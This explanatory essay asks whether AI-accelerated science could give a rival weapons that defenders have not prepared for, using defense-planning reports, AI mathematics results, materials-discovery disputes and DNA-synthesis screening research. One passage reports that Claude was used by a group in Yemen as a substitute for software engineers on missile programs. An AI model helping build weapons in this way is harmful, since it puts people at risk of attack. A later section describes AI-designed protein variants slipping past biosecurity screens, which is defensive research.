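# Preparing defenses against unknown weapons from AI-accelerated science

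## What is technology surprise, and why does AI raise the question again?

Technology surprise is a rival's use of a technical capability that the defender did not expect, or did not expect so soon. The term comes from military planning and intelligence, and covers cases as different as an aircraft that radar cannot detect and a homemade roadside bomb. It is a problem because defense ministries prepare for war by listing threats and fitting their budgets, stockpiles and shelters to that list. They decide, for example, how many interceptors they need for one kind of missile and how many vaccine doses for one kind of virus. If a rival uses something that is not on the list, the money already spent may buy little protection, and the defender has to work out what the new capability is before it can start on a response.

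The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of the US Army's research programs by a committee of the country's main scientific advisory body, defines surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. The army plans its projects and budgets several years ahead, and the committee argued that the more firmly an organization holds to predictable routine, the more a surprise disrupts it. An earlier National Academies report, *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, records a symposium at which intelligence analysts complained that most of their work looked about five years ahead, while buying a major new weapon system took around twenty.

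### Basic terms

A specific defense protects against one identified kind of threat, as a vaccine does against a known virus. It can work very well against that threat and do nothing against another. General adaptive capacity helps against many threats, including unforeseen ones. It consists of reserves, dispersal, spare production, and the ability to learn and to field new equipment fast. An air force that spreads its aircraft over forty airfields instead of four gains some of this capacity, because the fleet becomes harder to destroy with almost any weapon.

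A countermeasure is a device, tactic or practice that reduces the effect of a particular weapon once the defender understands it. For example, British aircrews in the Second World War dropped metal strips, called chaff, to fool German radar.

How much harm a surprise does before the countermeasure arrives depends on two intervals. Warning time runs from the moment the defender learns of a weapon to the weapon's first use. Response time runs from that same moment to the day when a working countermeasure is in use at scale. Suppose that an intelligence service learns in January of a rival's new missile, that the rival first fires it in June, and that the defender has jammers with all its units by March of the following year. Warning time is five months and response time is fourteen. For the nine months in between, the rival can fire the missile at forces that have no answer to it. In general:

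exposure = response time − warning time

If warning time is as long as response time or longer, the defender is ready on the first day and the exposure is nil.

Warning time can also be negative, when the target discovers a technology only after it has been used. Participants in the symposium listed four moments at which someone might recognize a surprise: when a rival develops the technology, when it decides on a hostile act, when it uses the technology, and when the target discovers the use. The target of a bomb discovers its use immediately, but a theft of identity data may go unnoticed for months or years. The participants thought that this lag between use and discovery was growing, especially in attacks on computer networks. If the defender in the example had discovered the rival's weapon three months after its first use, warning time would have been minus three months, and the same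 fourteen-month response would have left seventeen months of exposure.

Part of the response time passes before anyone builds anything. The 2026 committee described a first stage, in which people notice the event and slow down or freeze, and a second, in which they collect information and decide what to do.

### Four types of surprise

Participants at the National Academies symposium on April 29, 2009, found that they had no standard definition of technology surprise. The event's sponsor, the Defense Warning Office of the Defense Intelligence Agency (the US military's intelligence service), supplied a four-part definition. The 2026 committee adopted it again with its own examples.

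| Type | What catches the defender out | Example given in 2009 | Example given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Breakthrough | A major and rare advance in science or engineering | None | US stealth aircraft, which Soviet radar could not reliably detect |
| 2. Revealed secret | Hidden progress by another party comes to light | Soviet production of biological agents, more than 21 years after Moscow pledged to stop | British decoding of the German Enigma cipher machine |
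| 3. Faster progress than expected | A known technology arrives early | North Korea's nuclear program | British radar in the Battle of Britain |
| 4. New use of known technology | Existing tools serve an unforeseen purpose | Airliners as weapons on September 11, 2001; more lethal roadside bombs in Iraq | German tank divisions in France in 1940 |

The types overlap. The table lists stealth as a breakthrough, but the National Academies add in a footnote that the American designers built on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. In that sense, the Soviet Union had the science first but lacked the aircraft. The National Academies report that a second symposium, in 2010, sorted surprises into breakthroughs, new uses of existing technology and unexpectedly rapid progress. It dropped the revealed secret as a separate category, which seems reasonable, since a rival can keep any of the other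 three secret.

The types of surprise on the list differ in how much of a defender's preparation remains useful. When a known technology arrives early, the defender has foreseen the threat but misjudged the date. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years before US intelligence had expected it, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper. American planners already knew what an atomic bomb was and what it did. Less preparation remains useful when someone finds a new use for old tools. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the hobby drones that soldiers in Ukraine turned into artillery spotters and small bombers. Every component was on sale, but armies had not arranged their defenses around the combination. Even so, a defender who sees such a drone once can buy the same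 model and take it apart. Only a true breakthrough can leave the defender without the science needed to understand it.

Breakthroughs are also the type of surprise that most writers on the subject worry about least. Langan Riekhof and Lin think the emergence of a new technology is now less likely to come as a surprise, because so much research is public. They expect unplanned uses and slow side effects to pose the greater risk. They add that early reports of a real breakthrough are hard to tell from error or hype, so a defender may see the announcement and not believe it.

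They also make surprise depend on the observer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it shocked US policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but not most AI researchers, who had been reading the Chinese papers. The defender in the definition of technology surprise is therefore best understood as the people who decide on budgets and forces, because it helps them little if a specialist somewhere expected the development.

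### Known surprises and surprising surprises

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US secretary of defense, classified surprises differently. *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010) divided the surprises of the past century by how much the victim could have known. "Known surprises" are the few that the United States should have seen coming but did not adequately prepare for. The evidence for them is clear and the possible damage catastrophic, but the remedy is expensive and goes against military habit. The board put space, cyber and nuclear threats in this class. "Surprising surprises" are the many that someone might have anticipated but that were hidden among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities, too many for any country to pursue. The National Academies later restated the scheme and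 included in the second class "true surprises," which nobody had anticipated.

The board concluded that surprise seldom results from a failure of imagination. John and Stein wrote that in both classes, the bigger problem was failing to decide which possibilities to act on, and how far. They thought the United States was seldom unaware of a new technology. More often, a rival used an old technology in a new way or fielded an anticipated one faster than expected. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Creating Capability Surprise* (2009), a briefing from a US defense research center, adapts the board's list of reasons why past surprises succeeded. Some victims believed that the enemy was incapable of the act or would not dare. Others imagined the event but thought it was years away, or judged it likely but did not pursue it properly. Nearly all of these errors concerned a threat that somebody had already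 identified.

The board's diagnosis reflects some hindsight. After an attack, investigators can almost always find a memo in which someone predicted it, but they don't count the many memos predicting things that never happened. The board partly concedes this when it says that the second class lies buried among other possibilities. Still, if defenders mostly fail to choose among threats they can describe, choosing better will help a great deal. The board's recommendations, such as a standing office for assessment and warning, follow from that reasoning.

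The historical record behind the diagnosis comes from research done at a human pace. Breakthroughs were rare, and a new weapon usually took years to get from the laboratory to the field, which gave a rival's intelligence service time to notice. AI raises the question again because it might change both conditions.

### The claim about AI

AI-accelerated science is research in which AI systems do enough of the work to make discovery or design much faster than it is with human teams alone. Of the four types of surprise, it would most directly increase the first and third, breakthroughs and early arrivals. Two groups of authors have claimed that such research, or the AI systems behind it, could give one state a decisive weapon.

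The first comes from RAND, a US research organization with long ties to the military. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, might produce a "wonder weapon". A wonder weapon is a suddenly available capability that gives its first holder a decisive military advantage. His example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer defenses that its owner could strike first and completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as able as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The testimony draws on a paper he wrote with his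 colleague Joel Predd.

Mitre hedged the claim. He called AGI plausible and its pace uncertain, and the wonder weapon is only one of his five problems. In discussing the second, he cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz and said that in military history the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. On that view, AI would shift the balance gradually, for instance between mass and precision, meaning precision-guided munitions (bombs, shells or missiles that steer themselves or that an operator steers to the target). Mitre did not say which of the two problems he thought more likely. According to the transcript his employer published, he did urge the government, in a video accompanying the testimony, to look for possible pathways to a wonder weapon and to have plans ready in case China gets ahead.

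*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to speed up all later military innovation. It distinguishes two levels of advantage that a "superweapon" might confer. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would free it from deterrence too, but this requires the means to defeat a rival's second-strike force, the nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. The paper's examples include sensing that would reveal the position of submarines, a way to locate mobile missile launchers, and a missile defense good enough to stop the retaliation. The list ends with "unknown unknowns", superweapons beyond today's foresight.

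Most of the capabilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list are therefore not unknown in the sense that matters here. Cyberattack was on the Defense Science Board's list of known surprises in 2008. Planners can also describe submarine detection and missile defense, watch for them and fund defenses against them, even if AI delivered them early. They would be surprises of timing or degree. The last item on their list is the only one that specific defenses cannot address, and Hendrycks and colleagues give it a single sentence. They could hardly give an example, because a weapon they could describe would no longer be unknown. The case for taking it seriously has to be indirect. Past science has produced weapons that almost nobody expected, and much faster science might produce more of them, with less time between discovery and first use.

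Both texts argue about possible futures, using "might", "may" and "could". Neither reports an existing weapon of this kind, and neither passage estimates how likely the event is. Other analysts argue that belief in a decisive first-mover advantage has effects that need managing, whether or not the belief is true. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, warns that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage could itself drive an all-out race and put the United States at serious risk. Mitre similarly told the senators that what states believe about AGI could become as important as the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues expect frightened rivals to consider sabotage, and a government could decide on sabotage based on a forecast alone.

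## Can AI-accelerated science produce weapons nobody has prepared for?

Mitre told the Senate that AI might produce a wonder weapon, but he did not explain how research would lead to one. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give a more detailed argument in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They write from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps design US nuclear weapons. They start from the conditions under which scientists work rather than from a particular weapon, partly because they think it is often easier to warn about a class of threats than to work out how to create one.

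### Two clocks

Governments plan major weapon systems decades ahead. The United States expects the F-35 fighter, its next land-based nuclear missile and the Columbia-class submarine to remain in service until late this century. A government buying such a system has to estimate what science will make possible over the system's whole service life. For instance, a missile submarine is worth its price only as long as nobody learns how to find it.

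Generous and colleagues describe two clocks, one marking the pace of a country's own defense programs and the other the pace of science and technology, which determines what adversaries can do. They claim that AI will break the synchronization between the two, which planning has relied on.

Their evidence is retrospective. They imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 trying to predict when certain breakthroughs would come by extrapolating from the rate of progress at the time.

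| Field | Earlier rate of progress | What an AI system achieved | When the earlier rate would have got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016 | AlphaFold's predictions, nearly indistinguishable from experimental measurement | The 2070s |
| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | FourCastNet, up to 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation | 2045 |
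| Materials | About 2,500 new stable structures a year | Nearly 400,000 new stable compounds | After more than a century |

The projections are easy to reproduce. Accuracy in predicting protein structure had been rising by about 0.8 percentage points a year. A 45,000-fold speedup takes between 15 and 16 doublings, or about 23 years at 18 months per doubling. Finding 400,000 compounds would take 160 years at 2,500 a year. All three fields have military uses. Protein structure matters for biosecurity, simulations of this type underlie modern weapons design, and new materials could go into armor or stealth aircraft.

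The examples show that a sensible analyst could have been wrong by decades. They are weaker evidence about science in general, because Generous and colleagues picked them after the fact from among AI's best-known successes. A fair test would also count the fields in which little changed. FourCastNet learned from decades of weather records, and the designer of an entirely new weapon would have no comparable records. None of the three comparisons measures how long it takes to turn a result into a working device.

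These systems date from about 2023 and each did one kind of task. Generous and colleagues expect more general AI models to speed up research by combining ideas from distant fields. They cite Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who found that important materials innovations came more than 50 percent slower on average, and in some cases more than a decade later, when the researchers who held the necessary ideas were separated by several acquaintances. An AI model that has read the literature of both fields does not have to wait for those researchers to meet.

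### Cheap search

The other half of the argument is about cost. Generous and colleagues think it is now affordable to try ten thousand solutions to some hard scientific problems, which research managers have long assumed is too expensive. These problems are well defined, require expert knowledge from several fields, and have solutions that are cheap to check. Their examples are code-breaking and detecting undersea vehicles.

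The paper illustrates the economics with factorization, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to give a large one. Much of today's encryption depends on this being hard. Suppose six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising new idea a year. Their salaries come to $1.44 million, which the paper treats as perhaps a million dollars per idea. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work by themselves, could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. If the total is $300, each attempt costs 30 cents, and would be better value than the human idea even if it were three million times less likely to succeed.

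That figure depends almost entirely on cheap checking. Anyone can check a claimed factorization by multiplying the numbers together. If every idea, human or AI, instead needed a $1 million field trial, an AI idea would cost about $1 million in all and a human idea about $2 million, so the AI idea would have to be at least half as likely to work. A thousand attempts would cost a billion dollars. Submarine detection probably lies between these cases. A computer can score a new method against recorded data at little cost, but a navy would want trials at sea before it relied on the result.

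Generous and colleagues concede that, to their knowledge, AI has not yet led to a breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. They add that this is no reassurance, because a state that made such a discovery would hide it. That is fair, but it means the absence of known cases is consistent with both their view and the opposite one. They call it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are using supercomputers, or soon will be, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, but they cite no evidence. They also have an institutional interest in raising the alarm, since they want the government to build an AI defense research facility for the national laboratories.

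### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics has since provided a good test of search that takes little effort, because computers can do much of the checking. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. The software rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing the accompanying prose is.

Early claims that AI had solved open mathematical problems were unreliable. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI manager said GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then had to retract the claim because the model had only found existing papers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time.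 This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis on the distribution of prime numbers.

Forecasters had not expected this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had put the chance of another of these problems being solved by the end of the year at 10 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The problem had been famous since 1859 and specialists were following AI's progress closely, so this was an early arrival under the four-part definition.

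The checking was also fast. Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than any person could read, but volunteers published their certification of it the day after the release. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had also confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics.

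Outsiders can still trust some AI mathematics results much more than others. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, about one in eleven of the attempted problems has a claimed solution. This supports the Los Alamos point about economics, because a low success rate hardly matters when a result takes so little computing.

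OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers built on it. It revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his specialty and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

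Even a Lean proof can leave doubts about the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written proof, although Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. The article also reports that in late October OpenAI said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium problem from particle physics. Outsiders could not assess that claim because OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists studied it.

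These results are good evidence that AI can overturn expert forecasts where answers are easy to check, but they are not evidence of a weapon. The Riemann proof gives little immediate help even to a code-breaker, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and anyone designing an algorithm could already have relied on it. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

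### Materials and the flight test vehicle

Most weapons are physical objects, and materials science has no equivalent of Lean, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. The dispute over the third Los Alamos example shows why this matters. The nearly 400,000 compounds were predictions by GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that calculated which crystal structures should be stable. A structure predicted to be stable may be hard to make, or may be a minor and useless variation on a known compound. Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), reviewed the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

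A related dispute concerned A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that tried to make materials predicted by computer. Its builders reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) reexamined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. It argued that the automated analysis had misread the measurements and that many of the products were already known.

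Both critiques are two years old and concern systems much less general than the models of late 2026, so they do not settle what AI can do for materials now. They do weaken the 160-year comparison, because it compares structures that chemists had established over decades with a list of candidates. A defense planner would need to know how much of GNoME's output someone has made, measured and found useful, and that number is far smaller.

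A more recent case comes from the US nuclear weapons program. The Genesis Mission is a White House initiative, led by the Department of Energy, to connect government supercomputers, AI models and classified data. Its aims include better warhead designs, new strategic materials and faster production. The administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US warheads, described an early product, Aires Tide, in the national security publication War on the Rocks. It is a flight-test vehicle, not a weapon, and it measures the conditions that a weapon would meet on the way to its target.

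The design process resembled the Los Alamos idea of low-effort search. Engineers entered the specifications, and a commercial AI model generated thousands of initial options. Simulations on the supercomputer El Capitan narrowed them down, and the engineers and the model then repeatedly refined the design. Humans made the final choice, and a metal 3D printer produced the body. The administrator expects that developing such vehicles inside the laboratories could cut the cost of a flight test from $1–2 million per vehicle, perhaps by a factor of ten.

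He is promoting his own agency's program, so his estimates call for some caution, but his article also describes what AI did not speed up. An industry team spent most of a year installing the AI model on a classified computer before anyone could use it there. The laboratories depend on a crowded schedule of military flight tests. He writes that developing a thermonuclear warhead still takes years, and he expects no "silver bullet" to change that. Aires Tide is a new design for a kind of vehicle the laboratories already used, meant to make an existing step cheaper.

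### A new kind of weapon, or a known one sooner?

The clearest public case of AI in weapons development also involves known weapons. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic had found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of human software engineers on three missile programs. The missiles ranged from a guided rocket to ones designed to fly much farther. The group test-fired one rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Anthropic had no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon.

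Missile defenses already exist for threats of these general types. If the programs had succeeded, a defender would have been surprised by who had the missiles and how soon, but its engineers would have understood the weapons' effects and could have built more of the defenses they already knew how to build. Such a surprise can still be serious, because a country that expects only a large state to have long-range guided missiles may have placed its interceptors in the wrong region or bought too few.

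The Los Alamos argument itself mostly implies surprises of this kind, in which a new method produces a familiar effect. AI agents can search for a solution with little effort only if someone has defined the problem well. A rival might have a million agents look for ways to locate submarines, but the defender has also known for decades that its submarines would be vulnerable if someone could locate them. The defender can therefore start preparing, for example by moving some of its deterrent off submarines, although it may be unable to devise a countermeasure until it learns the method.

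The limit may be temporary if AI models begin to choose problems as well as solve them. Several mathematicians who read OpenAI's October manuscripts suggested that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a reporter's question about this, according to Infobae, so it remains unconfirmed. If the mathematicians are right, AI has started to do the part of research from which an unforeseen class of weapon would have to come. It would still need some way to recognize a military use when it found one, which a proof checker cannot provide.

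### The slow steps after discovery

Skeptics object that discovery is only a small part of what makes a weapon matter, because someone must also build it, test it, produce it in quantity, and train people to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI methods are invented, developed into applications, and adopted at different speeds. In their view, adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to reorganize their buildings and the way people worked.

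Ding (2024), a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gained lasting power from technologies such as machine tools and computing more by spreading them widely through the economy than by inventing them first. His reasoning is close to the view that Mitre took from Horowitz.

These arguments apply better to a general shift in military power than to a single weapon. A state can use a small number of very destructive devices without first reorganizing its whole economy, and a secret program can take risks that a hospital or an airline would refuse. The narrower point about testing and production is harder to rebut, as a small calculation with assumed numbers shows.

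Suppose that a weapons program takes 120 months, with 60 months of research and design followed by 60 months of testing and production. If AI makes research and design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the program takes 66 months. More generally:

total time = research and design time ÷ speedup + testing and production time

| Assumed case | Research and design | Testing and production | Total | Overall gain |
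|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 months | 60 months | 120 months | None |
| Research and design ten times faster | 6 months | 60 months | 66 months | 1.8 times |
| Research and design take no time at all | 0 months | 60 months | 60 months | 2 times |
| Research and design ten times faster, testing and production twice as fast | 6 months | 30 months | 36 months | 3.3 times |

Speeding up laboratory work tenfold therefore speeds up the whole program less than twofold. Even instant research would save only six more months. Further progress then has to come from test ranges and factories, where halving the time spent saves 30 months.

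The result depends on how the program divides its time. If research and design took 108 of the 120 months, as they might for a capability that is mostly software, the same tenfold speedup would cut the total to under 23 months, making the program about 5.3 times faster. Attacks through newly found software flaws are an obvious candidate for this faster group, unlike a new missile or submarine.

Even a gain of 1.8 times is a concern, because it brings the weapon forward by four and a half years, which is close to the error in US intelligence's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb. The defender's own programs also have slow steps. Generous and colleagues note that the United States began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. A defender that needs new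 hardware to respond therefore benefits little from its own faster research.

How much faster research shortens a defender's warning time depends on which stage of a weapon's development the defender usually detects. Test launches and new factories are easier to observe from outside than work on a computer. A defender that first learns of a weapon from its tests may get about as much warning as before. One that relies on signs from the research stage, such as scientists who stop publishing or a growing laboratory, will have much less time to notice them.

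### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think such bottlenecks will not prevent an enormous acceleration. They wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The abstract says that AI could drive a century of technological progress "over just a few years". In the body of the paper, they defend the more modest claim that a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI can substitute for human researchers.

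Their argument begins with the amount of research effort. The human contribution grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that the AI contribution is growing at least 25-fold a year, as developers add computing power and make the models more efficient. The AI contribution is still small, so it hardly affects the total. They expect it to match the human contribution within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. After that, the total would grow almost as fast as the AI contribution.

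They then calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to increase about 600-fold over that decade. This allows for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, and for researchers who work in parallel duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows by a factor of ten million in the decade after it reaches human level, though a later passage gives the lower bound as ten billion. Either increase would far exceed the 600-fold requirement.

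To illustrate the pace, they compress the past century into a decade, which would leave around 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The illustration assumes that factory construction speeds up as much as physics, so it describes what a uniform acceleration would mean but is not evidence that one would occur. They say progress would be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology moving faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

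MacAskill and Moorhouse address the objection about experiments. They accept that laboratory work and equipment would slow progress, so they raise the required growth in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which their scenarios still exceed. This assumes that enough additional thinking can make up for missing experiments. In the worked example it cannot, because testing and production still take 60 months however much research the program does. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how far thought can replace physical work, which the growth rate of AI effort does not determine.

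Researchers with almost unlimited thinking time might need far fewer experiments. They could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and design the rest to yield as much information as possible. Aires Tide is a small example, in which simulation reduced thousands of options to a few before anyone printed one. It is uncertain how far this extends to an unfamiliar weapon. Simulations are reliable under conditions where earlier measurements have confirmed their assumptions, and a weapon based on new physics or a new material would probably fall outside those conditions.

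They also point out that overall progress is an average. The world might get its century of progress even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced fast enough. For a defense planner, this suggests that early surprises would come mostly from capabilities that consist of software and analysis, such as code-breaking, cyberattack and new ways of finding targets in sensor data. It gives much less reason to expect a century's worth of new missiles, explosives or armor on the same schedule.

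There is still little evidence about the overall pace. In *Love it or loathe it, AI is birthing a golden age*, an enthusiastic account of AI in science, Smith (2026) already sees signs of a speedup but says it is far too early to tell how much AI will raise productivity across the economy.

Robots would weaken the bottleneck argument more than faster research could. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI will eventually direct machines that can do nearly all skilled physical work, including building more machines and factories. Industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months, and testing and production would no longer take a fixed 60 months. They admit that people would have to help build the first such robots, so growth would start relatively gradually. Until then, a state that wants large numbers of a new physical weapon will still need test ranges, factories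 and time, even if its scientists finish the design in weeks.

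## Why do defenses built for known threats miss new ones?

Even if a rival takes years to build and test a new weapon, the defender's existing defenses may not work against it. There are four main reasons. Many defenses identify a danger by comparing it with a list of known ones. Planners spend most on the threats they consider likely. Attackers look for whatever the defense leaves uncovered. Large weapon systems stay in service for decades after their designers decided what they would have to survive.

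### Recognition by list

Biologists can order custom synthetic DNA from companies. Some sequences carry the instructions for a toxin or a virus, so many companies screen their orders. A 2026 review, *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, describes the usual method. Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The company also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

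DNA screening software can only flag a dangerous sequence that resembles something in its database. A study led by Microsoft researchers, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), examined what happens when the resemblance is weak. The researchers used openly available AI software to design altered versions of hazardous proteins, more than 75,000 of them according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They worked with four commercial DNA companies to find out whether screening tools would flag the DNA for these versions, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the research.

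The tools did not detect them reliably, and thousands passed. The team then patched the tools. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the patched tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. All the versions were computer predictions, so the team could not tell how many would have worked as real proteins.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) report a later laboratory test on harmless proteins, which suggested that the AI tools might not yet be able to design a protein that keeps its function and differs enough from the original to pass an updated screen. They also gave the patched software a harder test by providing less of each sequence. Two of the four tools held up without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved on the originals. Before the upgrades, one of those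 two had missed many hazardous sequences, and the other had flagged many harmless ones. Making a screen stricter is therefore not enough, because a company's staff would have to review too many innocent orders.

All four tools flagged fewer sequences as their resemblance to known proteins fell. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that existing screens would become ineffective if AI could design working proteins with minimal similarity to natural ones, which current models appear largely unable to do. The alternative is software that predicts what a protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a proposal from May 2026, argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry restrict which proteins can function, and suggests starting with toxins.

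No such tool is ready for use yet. It would also still depend on a list, but of harmful functions instead of harmful sequences. Such a list would be harder to evade, though a protein that did harm in a way nobody had described could still pass.

### Tuning to expected shocks

A defender cannot protect everything equally, so it makes sense to devote more resources to likely threats. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied the drawbacks of doing so with a simple model of a forest, a grid of 32 by 32 sites that each hold a tree or stand empty. A spark lands on one site, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks usually land and wants as many trees as possible to survive on average.

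The best layouts have many firebreaks where sparks are common, which keeps fires there small, and few where sparks are rare, which leaves large unbroken stands of trees. With one planting method, live trees still covered more than 90 percent of the sites after an average spark.

The layout works badly if the pattern of sparks changes. When sparks fall evenly across a forest designed for a different distribution, large fires become more frequent than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let the fire through. A randomly planted forest is much less sensitive to such changes, but with the same number of trees its fires are much larger on average. Carlson and Doyle use the term "highly optimized tolerance" for the way a system tuned to expected shocks handles them very well but becomes fragile to unexpected ones.

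They caution that the model does not realistically represent any particular system, but they see the same combination in power grids. Protective relays keep a grid running through most disturbances, yet small events have set off cascading failures that cost billions of dollars. Later mathematical work gives some support for a general tradeoff. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that networks with linear dynamics, a simplified class, cannot maximize both robustness and performance.

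Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, write the tradeoff as a budget problem. A planner divides a fixed budget R among several threats. Threat i has probability pᵢ and receives protection rᵢ. If it occurs, it causes a loss lᵢ, which falls as rᵢ rises. The planner's task is to:

minimize p₁l₁ + p₂l₂ + … + pₙlₙ, while keeping r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ R

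In the one-dimensional version of their model, the loss is proportional to 1/r − 1, where r runs from 0 (no protection) to 1 (full protection and no loss). The best amount to spend on each threat is then proportional to the square root of its probability:

rᵢ = R × √pᵢ ÷ (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √pₙ)

The table applies this rule to four invented threats, with a budget of 1.

| Threat | Assumed chance in a year | Share of the budget | Loss if it happens |
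|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 60% | 0.67 |
| B | 9% | 30% | 2.33 |
| C | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| D | 0% | 0% | Unlimited in the formula |

Threat D receives nothing because the planner multiplies any loss avoided there by zero, so spending on D cannot reduce the expected loss the planner is minimizing. At the best allocation, a little more money would reduce that loss by the same amount whether spent on A, B or C. The formula puts no limit on the damage that could result from leaving D undefended, though in practice the defender cannot lose more than everything it has.

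A planner who assigns a remote threat even a very small probability, rather than zero, will buy some protection against it. Threat C is 36 times less likely than A but still gets a sixth as much money.

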